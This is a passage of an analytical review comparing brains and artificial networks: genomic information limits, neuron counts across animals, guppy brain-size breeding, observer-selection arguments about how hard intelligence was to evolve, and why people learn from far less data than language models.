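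Selection hasn't shaped most of the human genome. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated that selection tends to remove changes in 8.2% of it. That share of the genome's 6×10⁹ bits is about 5×10⁸ bits, or 62 megabytes, which has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, use a slightly lower percentage and get 49 megabytes, which they compare to the text of about 80 English books.

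Peck and Waxman then explain why such counts are unreliable. They describe a model in which every site in a genome affects how useful all the others are. With five million sites, evolution stops after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would do harm. Selection now protects every site, so the usual count would be ten million bits of information, even though nearly all the sites are still in their original random state.

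Counting protected sites can also miss information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated 1,000 sites that each had a tiny effect on one trait. Selection made the better variant slightly more common at each site, which added only about 0.09 bits per site but 88 bits in total for the trait. They think the human genome probably contains far less information than the maximum of 6×10⁹ bits. They also prove a limit on how much information selection can add per generation, which depends on the size of the population and how much its members differ in fitness.

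Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so ours could have been longer, and he suggests that our genome's small capacity may be an advantage. But a longer genome would allow a more detailed brain only if selection could fill the extra length with useful information and protect that information from mutation.

### How much intricacy selection could specify

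Whatever the exact total, selection must have specified rules that produce the human brain's connections during development, since it can't have specified each connection individually. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded and each new individual decodes as it grows. A very short rule can produce a large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

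Most of the fine detail in an adult brain must therefore come from repeated use of the same rules, from chance or from learning. Detail that arises by chance and does nothing useful isn't intricacy. Learned detail may be useful, but a machine could also learn it, without anyone copying it from a brain.

The brain's inherited design could still be complex. A basic program that defines and trains a language model takes a few hundred lines. If just 1% of the 62 megabytes concerned the brain, that would be about 600 kilobytes, many times the length of the program. The bottleneck rules out an inherited wiring diagram, but it leaves room for thousands of cell types, special circuits and inbuilt rewards. The amount of information is also a poor measure of its importance, because a short rule for how synapses learn could matter more than a long description of an instinct.

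### Compressing trained networks

The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* proposes that the genomic bottleneck helps explain why animals need so little data, and that a version of it could make artificial networks learn more efficiently. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador and Alexei Koulakov, tried this on a small scale in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

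They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair sets all the connections in the large network. The team trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They then measured the rebuilt network's performance before any further training, the equivalent of ability at birth.

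| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Fully trained, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on all of these. When the team shuffled the connections that the small network produced for the digit task, the score fell to chance, so the ability came from the pattern of connections and not just from their typical strengths. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill when it was compressed about 3,500-fold. A brain would need far more compression, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method suits large networks because the labels grow only slightly longer as the number of units increases.

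Results were mixed on whether a compressed start helps a network learn something new, which matters more for general problem solving. A network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. But compression on photographs cut the training needed to recognise house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, as much as copying the whole uncompressed network did. When the team transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one.

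The most encouraging result came from a simulated running cheetah. Uncompressed networks often moved it forward in odd ways, such as sliding it on its back, while compressed ones made it run normally. When the team increased gravity by 50%, both did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster. Compression seems to have discarded tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

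On the photograph task itself, however, compression didn't make learning faster. The networks started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as any other network. A head start on a known task isn't enough for the Transmitter's proposal, which requires learning unfamiliar things from little data.

The method also passes on what each large network has learned, whereas an animal's experience doesn't rewrite its genes in this way. Other researchers have avoided this shortcut. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to adjust only the probabilities of connection between types of neuron. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without first learning how. Such rules are compact, because 100 cell types need only 100 × 100,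 or 10,000, probabilities, however many neurons the network has.

Compression also seems to favour repetition. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of one module and compared two ways of setting the connections between modules. Ordinary training gave each pair of modules an unrelated pattern of connections. When a small network generated the connections instead, the patterns were nearly the same throughout, and small modules coped better with random disturbances. The repeated pattern resembles the fairly uniform structure of the cortex, although the experiment covered only two simple memory tasks.

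These experiments make it plausible that selection could encode a lot of inborn skill in a small genome. Zador argues that selection would favor inborn skill, because a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, unless conditions change so fast that learning is more useful. Much of the brain's evolved intricacy may therefore serve particular skills. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig, and a foal can walk within hours of birth.

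Structure of that sort is a by-product where unfamiliar problems are concerned. Intricacy causes general ability only if some of the inherited rules improve learning itself, perhaps by giving people useful expectations about the world. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest extending their method so that the small network specifies how the large one learns as well as how it is wired, which would test this more directly.

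## What brain size, wiring and ways of life show in other animals

Ngo imagined giving every species a human-sized brain. Nobody can run that experiment, but animals already differ in neuron count, wiring and way of life. If the number of neurons explains general ability, the species with the most neurons should cope best with unfamiliar problems. If organisation or way of life matters more, some animals should do much better or worse than their neuron counts suggest.

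### Counting neurons

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a better way to count them. Researchers break brain tissue down in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stir the liquid, count the nuclei in small samples and use a marker to tell which ones came from neurons.

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares neuron counts across groups of mammals. Rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size, so the same increase makes a primate brain only 11 times as heavy. At the human brain's weight of 1.5 kilograms, a rodent brain would have 12 billion neurons and a typical primate brain 93 billion. The measured human count was 86 billion, which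 suggests that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Neuron counts explain some differences in behaviour that brain weight can't. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey, but the capuchin has more than twice as many neurons and behaves far more flexibly.

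Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male elephant and found three times as many as a human has. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and also contributes to thought. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, whereas this elephant had 45. The extra neurons may help to control the trunk or to process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

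Elephants have more neurons than people but are not better at solving new problems, which counts against the idea that the total number of neurons determines general ability. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number in the cortex matters instead. This fits the data, but Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide, and changed the claim because of the elephant data. The narrower claim also lends some support to the intricacy explanation, because it makes ability depend on where the neurons are and what they connect to.

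Human neuron counts are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons is the average of four men's brains. With so few brains, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. One of these brains weighed just over 1 kilogram but had about 10 billion more neurons than another that weighed nearly 1.4 kilograms.

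Estimates of the number of neurons in the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with counts from 7.2 to 32 billion, and the lowest is only slightly above the count for the elephant. An older estimate, based on the density of neurons in a few patches of cortex, gave the false killer whale about 11 billion and people 11.5 billion. So people clearly have more cortical neurons than monkeys, but their lead over the largest-brained mammals depends more on the method.

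None of these counts measures computation directly. They leave out the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s depends on both.

### Small brains with many neurons

Crows and parrots use tools, plan for future needs and solve problems that people once thought only primates could solve, despite having very small brains. Vanderbilt University's announcement *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) suggests they can do this because their forebrains hold many neurons for their size. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), the study behind the announcement, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

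Bird brains therefore look much less mysterious if the number of neurons matters. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that bird species with more neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, come up with more new behaviours. But Herculano-Houzel, who helped lead the 2016 study, acknowledges that nobody has firmly established how neuron counts relate to intelligence.

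A bird's pallium groups its neurons into clusters instead of the six layers of the mammalian cortex, so a six-layered cortex can't be what crows and monkeys have in common. But this difference in wiring may be shallower than it looks. According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, the sensory parts of the pallium contain columns of neurons that seem to work much as columns in the cortex do. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth goes further and says that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering sequences of events.

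If Roth is right, the same circuits have evolved several times, which suggests that they are useful. But they can't explain why a person is better than a honeybee at working out a new game, because both have them.

All these comparisons leave it unclear which trait makes an animal good at solving problems, because animals with many neurons often also have long childhoods and complicated social lives. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one trait and leaves the others alone.

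### Breeding fish for bigger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues came close to this with guppies, small fish that breed quickly. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared the weights with those predicted from the parents' body lengths. From each group they bred two lines, one from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their size and one from the offspring of the 15 with the smallest.

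The guppy lines diverged quickly. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that relative brain size in females differed by 9.0% between the lines after two generations and by 10.3% after three. Later, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, compared females whose relative brain mass differed by more than 15% and found that the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons, so the breeding had not just made the neurons larger.

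Large-brained females did better at a learning task involving numbers. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports that large-brained males did better at learning a route to a female. Further tests found advantages in choosing mates and inspecting predators. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that larger brains helped only females survive.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the claim that larger brains had caused better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that they were mistaken. Some caution still seems right. A fish might do better at a task because it is bolder, hungrier or sees more clearly, and breeding for brain size could have changed any of these. The number of fish also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because fish from the same line are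 relatives and there are only three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. By chance alone, all three large-brained lines would beat all three small-brained ones once in 20 times. The later tests used the same lines, so they aren't independent replications.

*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports the most relevant result for general problem solving. Female guppies learned which of two colours to choose, and the researchers then swapped the correct colour ten times. A fish that learns each swap from scratch will keep making the same number of mistakes, while one that notices the pattern can switch as soon as the old colour stops working. The researchers expected large-brained females to adopt the better strategy sooner, but brain size did not affect how soon the fish adopted it.

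These experiments are some evidence that the number of neurons matters. The breeders selected for brain size, not learning, yet several kinds of learning seem to have improved. That is a problem for a strict selection-pressure explanation, in which an ability improves only when selection favors it. But the extra neurons didn't help the fish learn how to learn, which is closer to what separates human from machine problem solving. We also can't infer much from a difference of 10% or 15% in a fish about what happens when a primate brain triples in size.

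### Small children and apes

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people are better than apes at everything or only at some things. They gave the same tests to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and orangutans. *The lemur baseline*, which reports a later study using the tests on lemurs, describes the 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden object as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and judging what another individual intended.

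*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that the children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tasks, while the children did far better than either ape on the social ones. If a larger brain made people better at everything, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues argued that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

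The ages make this conclusion less secure. A child of two and a half already has a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the chimpanzees had lived four times as long. Cannell's formula makes capability proportional to operations multiplied by learning time, which gives the child 3 × 2.5 / 10, or about three quarters, of the chimpanzee's total. His version of the computing-power explanation therefore roughly predicts the similar scores on the physical tasks, but it doesn't explain the children's lead on the social tasks.

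That lead may be partly due to the test. A human gave the demonstrations and pointing cues, so the children, unlike the apes, were learning from their own species. The tests may also be too coarse to compare general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* added control conditions to some tasks and found that monkeys did about as well as apes. The raven study found that ravens matched great apes too. If ravens, monkeys and chimpanzees all score similarly, the tests probably miss much of what separates them, and the children's tie with chimpanzees on physical tasks is less surprising.

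### Learning from others

Still, the results fit a theory in which human generality rests on cultural learning. In this theory, people start out with a narrow advantage over apes in copying and understanding others, and the advantage becomes general through what people learn from one another. A child can pick up counting, language and thousands of techniques that no individual could invent in a lifetime, and by adulthood she can use these on problems that nobody has shown her how to solve.

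The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that natural selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone, since both use much the same attention and memory. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this on two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans are sociable in the wild, while Bornean ones are more solitary. Zoos give both species similar conditions, so a difference in ability there is more likely to be inborn. In zoos, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as the hypothesis predicts.

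This gives some support to the selection-pressure explanation, because the two species differ in what their way of life rewards. But comparing two species provides only one data point, and they may differ for other reasons, such as food supply. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and better at controlling their impulses, so they may have succeeded through patience more than reasoning.

Octopuses show that flexible behaviour doesn't always need a social life. They use tools even though they live mostly alone and can't learn from their mothers, who usually die around the time the eggs hatch. Culture therefore isn't necessary for all problem solving, but it could still be necessary for human generality, since octopuses fall far short of people.

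### What else is different about a human brain

Human ancestors may have become better cultural learners through a change in the brain's design, brain growth, or both. Most of the obvious candidates for a brain structure special to humans have turned out to be weak. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) covers a study that found humans do not have an unusually large share of their neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that is important for planning. Many people had assumed that they did. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that humans have the number of cortical neurons expected from the rest of their brain, and that some other primates have a higher ratio.

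Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a similar result deeper in the brain, in the striatum, which helps animals choose actions and learn from rewards. In *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, neurons made up 26.2% of the cells in the human samples and a similar share in chimpanzees, but a larger share in macaques and marmosets.

Herculano-Houzel mentions possible remaining differences in the relative sizes of particular areas of the cortex, the amount of long-distance wiring in the prefrontal region and the size of certain parts of the cerebellum. She thinks these would add to the effect of having more neurons, not replace it.

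People have several working genes that chimpanzees lack, and these offer clues about both the size and the wiring of the brain. In experiments on animals and lab-grown tissue, two of them, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, increase the supply of cells that later produce neurons in the cortex. Another, SRGAP2C, makes synapses in mice mature more slowly and leaves each neuron with more of them, which might affect how a brain learns as well as how large it is. Nobody has shown that any of these genes makes a person better at solving unfamiliar problems.

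Overall, the anatomical evidence favours a difference in quantity over a new structure unique to humans. But two brains could have the same number of neurons in every region and still differ in how those neurons connect or when their synapses change, and cell counts wouldn't detect those differences.

### How hard general ability was to evolve

Human evolution could also be evidence about how much luck or special structure general ability requires. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since unguided evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. The argument assumes that such intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

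Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why the fact that we evolved can't establish this. Suppose that in one possible universe, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In another, evolution needs so much luck that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is the observation selection effect Ngo pointed to, a bias that arises because only some possible outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

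Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could easily have existed in a world without sonar, and if it were very hard to evolve, we would expect to find none. Its presence in bats and dolphins is therefore good evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. Intelligence is different because we could never have found that it had failed to evolve on our own planet.

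This also affects the estimate of evolution's computation. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers a single planet. If only one planet in a million succeeds, repeating the search would take a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

The size of the bias depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as a reason to favour theories in which more observers exist.

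They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up, and later learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under SSA alone, you start with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so your room number favours heads:

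P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

Under SIA, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so you end with even odds.

The same reasoning applies if the rooms are replaced with planets. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is not evidence for either universe over the other, since every observer in both comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of the universe where intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it has that many times more observers like us. Practically no evidence from biology could outweigh a factor that large.

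Some people will see this as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. But SSA is awkward too, because its answers can change with the reference class, and nothing in the rule settles which class to use. Shulman and Bostrom don't decide between the two. Anyone who accepts SIA can already conclude that general intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, while those who prefer SSA have to look at the details of what happened on Earth.

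### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

Under SSA, other clever animals are useful evidence because we could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Octopuses and crows have each evolved good memories and tool use since their lines split from ours. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

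So it probably doesn't take extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a brain like a crow's. But Shulman lists three possibilities that fit this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such brains. Getting from a crow's abilities to ours may require a very unlikely step. Or the luck may have come much earlier, if the wormlike ancestor happened to have neurons unusually well suited to building larger brains.

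Animals can also share more recent luck. Mammals and birds both had new opportunities after the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, so crows and apes aren't entirely independent examples of evolved intelligence. Octopuses are better evidence in this respect, because their lineage split from ours earlier and they live in the sea. But Shulman and Bostrom note that the way an octopus or a crow thinks may not scale up to general ability, just as a chess program's methods don't.

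The absence of other species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to reach it may take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct, as our species may have done to other humans such as the Neanderthals. Its members would then usually find no other species at their level, even if that level were easy to reach.

The timing of evolution provides a further clue. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed by time *t* of a habitable period *T* is therefore

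(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about four fifths of the way through that period. If there were one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished by this point. With seven, about 21% (0.8⁷) would have, and with twenty, about 1%. This timing fits a handful of hard steps much better than dozens.

The same model suggests that few of them happened recently. Suppose there were seven, and that the last was the arrival of human-level intelligence. The other six could have fallen at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about

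6 × 6 million / 4.5 billion = 0.8%

Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step has occurred since then. This counts against the idea that human brains acquired a series of improbable inventions that chimpanzees lack. The inference is consistent with growth in an existing design or a change in what selection favored. But the model limits only the number of very improbable steps, so ordinary selection could still have added considerable intricacy in 6 million years if each change was likely to arise.

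## Why people learn from less data than machines

People seem to need much less experience than machines to reach a given level of skill. This may be because the brain is bigger than any artificial network, or because people start with useful expectations, some of them inherited. The brain's learning method may also get more out of each experience than a machine's does, even when both start with the same knowledge.

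Patel, who interviewed Marblestone, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI has improved mainly because developers supply more and better data, and doubts that networks have become much more efficient learners. Samuel Knoche took nearly the opposite view in a LessWrong post, arguing that most of the difference in how much data people and machines need disappears when the two are compared like for like. A commenter on the post raised Patel's arguments against it, though Patel and Knoche weren't answering each other. Byrnes, whose views Knoche had criticised, also joined the discussion.

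### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 = 2.1×10⁸ words

He rounds this to 200 million tokens. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That ratio is right only towards the top of his range.

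| Tokens in training | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

The largest open models that Knoche lists trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times as much language as a person takes in, so "tens or hundreds of thousands" is a better summary. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times for a typical language model.

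Some of the extra text teaches machines facts and languages that no one person knows, but Patel argues convincingly that this breadth doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, a broadly educated model should learn new skills with little further training. But developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may attempt a practice task hundreds or thousands of times where a student would do it once or twice.

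Knoche points to cases where trained models learn quickly. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Both men seem to be right, because models learn quickly from text in their context but slowly when training has to build a skill into their parameters. Patel's evidence is about the slow kind of learning. It also shows how much data developers buy, which may be more than a model needs, since one trained model can serve millions of customers and developers want it to be reliable.

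### What a bigger network could save

One explanation for the difference is size. Larger networks need less data, and on Patel's figures the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters. He estimates how much data extra size could save from a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their training runs in the work that produced Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

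*L* is the loss, here the average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. On a fixed budget, a network with 1% more parameters therefore has to train on about 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about *a*% and raises the data term by about *b*%. The best split of the budget, which researchers call compute-optimal, is the point where the two changes cancel out:

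*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

At that point the size term is *b*/*a* times the data term, so the two terms together equal (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ.

Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the network can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′:

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

The original estimates were about 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*, which give an 8.5-fold saving. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them at about 0.35 and 0.37, which reduces the saving to about 7-fold. Patel puts it at about 10-fold. A network 20 times larger, roughly the size of a brain on his numbers, would need only 4 to 4.5 times less data. If machines use 100,000 times as much text as people, even infinitely large networks would still need more than 10,000 times as much.

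The calculation assumes, among other things, that the original network was compute-optimal. Developers often train a smaller network on more data than the compute-optimal amount, because small networks are cheaper to run. If a network was trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, replacing it with an infinitely large one would cut the data needed about 29-fold. That is a bigger reduction, but still far too small to explain the gap in data between people and machines.

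The saving depends heavily on the exponents, so Patel's further claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is too strong. If *a* and *b* were both 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000-fold. They would have to be about 0.06 for size to explain a 50,000-fold difference. Both sets of estimates are much higher than that, but they come from networks far smaller than a brain, and the trend might change at larger sizes.

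The formula also covers only one kind of learner, a transformer that reads mostly fresh text, and it can't predict how a different design or learning method would do. Its most serious limitation is that it compares networks at equal loss, which is not the same as equal ability. Knoche notes that language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token. After 200 million words, a person still has a higher loss than a leading model, so we can't use the formula to estimate how much text a machine would need to solve problems as well as a person.

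Still, the result is good evidence that enlarging today's networks wouldn't make them as data-efficient as people, which counts against size as the main explanation. This is consistent with Knoche's view that size is only one of several causes.

### Taking away what players know

Knoche attributes the difference in data mainly to priors, the expectations a learner brings to a task. These determine how much data the learner needs. Someone learning to drive already knows what roads, pedestrians and collisions are, and so has much less to learn than a network that starts from random numbers.

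Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that hid familiar cues by changing the game's appearance, but kept the layout, the rules and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

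| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Background textures hide platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
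| All these object cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

The most general expectations mattered most. Players lost some time when they couldn't recognise a key, but much more when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects. When every object cue was hidden, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

Hiding the cues made people about 11 times slower. The true effect may be larger, because many players dropped out of the hardest version and the time limit was 30 minutes. Players could also still use other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the team made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish it themselves, although they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

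To check whether the altered games were just harder to see, the team gave similar versions of a smaller game to a learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional design treats things that look alike as alike.

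People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the team replaced the familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million either way, so by this rough comparison people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The pictures therefore explain only a small part of the advantage, although a version that hid everything players know would probably have reduced it much further.

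This is strong evidence for priors, but people learn some of them, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The expectations that appear earliest were also the most useful in the game. This fits the idea that evolution supplied the most general ones, though infants can also learn something in two months.

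Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found almost four times as much reward, because the empty space contained hidden rewards. People learn quickly in situations like the ones that shaped their expectations, and they might lose most of their advantage in a world without objects or stable rules.

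### Giving a program what players know

If priors explain why people learn quickly, a program with similar priors should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Each object appeared as a plain coloured block, so neither the people nor the program could recognise a key or a monster by sight.

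EMPA assumes that a game contains different kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that things change when objects touch. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has observed, and uses those rules to simulate the results of possible moves. It also explores deliberately, so if it has never observed a red block touching a blue one, it may plan a long series of moves to test what happens.

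These assumptions make learning far easier. With ten kinds of object there are still more than 3.6×10³⁷ possible games, but

log₂(3.6×10³⁷) ≈ 125

so 125 observations that each ruled out half the remaining games would be enough to identify the right one. A network with no such assumptions has to consider enormously more possibilities.

The team measured learning efficiency by combining the share of levels a player completed with the number of steps per level. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

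A commenter on Knoche's post cited the EMPA study as evidence that human speed comes mostly from priors and not from a special learning algorithm. The study only partly supports that claim. EMPA failed many games when the team replaced its planned exploration with random moves, and it also did worse without its planning methods. Its priors weren't enough without good ways to explore and plan, so the result favours both structure and learning method as explanations. It gives little support to quantity, since EMPA was not a huge network.

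EMPA's prior was also unusually good. The program received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described its guesses in part of the language the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the world matches those assumptions less closely. EMPA shows that a program with strong priors can learn as fast as people, but people may learn that fast in a different way.

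Machines can also acquire a prior without evolution. Knoche describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on 160 million tokens from simple grid simulations, each with its own random rule. The model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that had not been trained on the simulations. Training first on the simulations also helped more than training first on ten times as much web text. The gain is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold difference between the amounts of data that people and machines learn from, but it came from data with no human content.

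### Learning from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what networks can learn from about as much language as a child gets. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that several studies suggest children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

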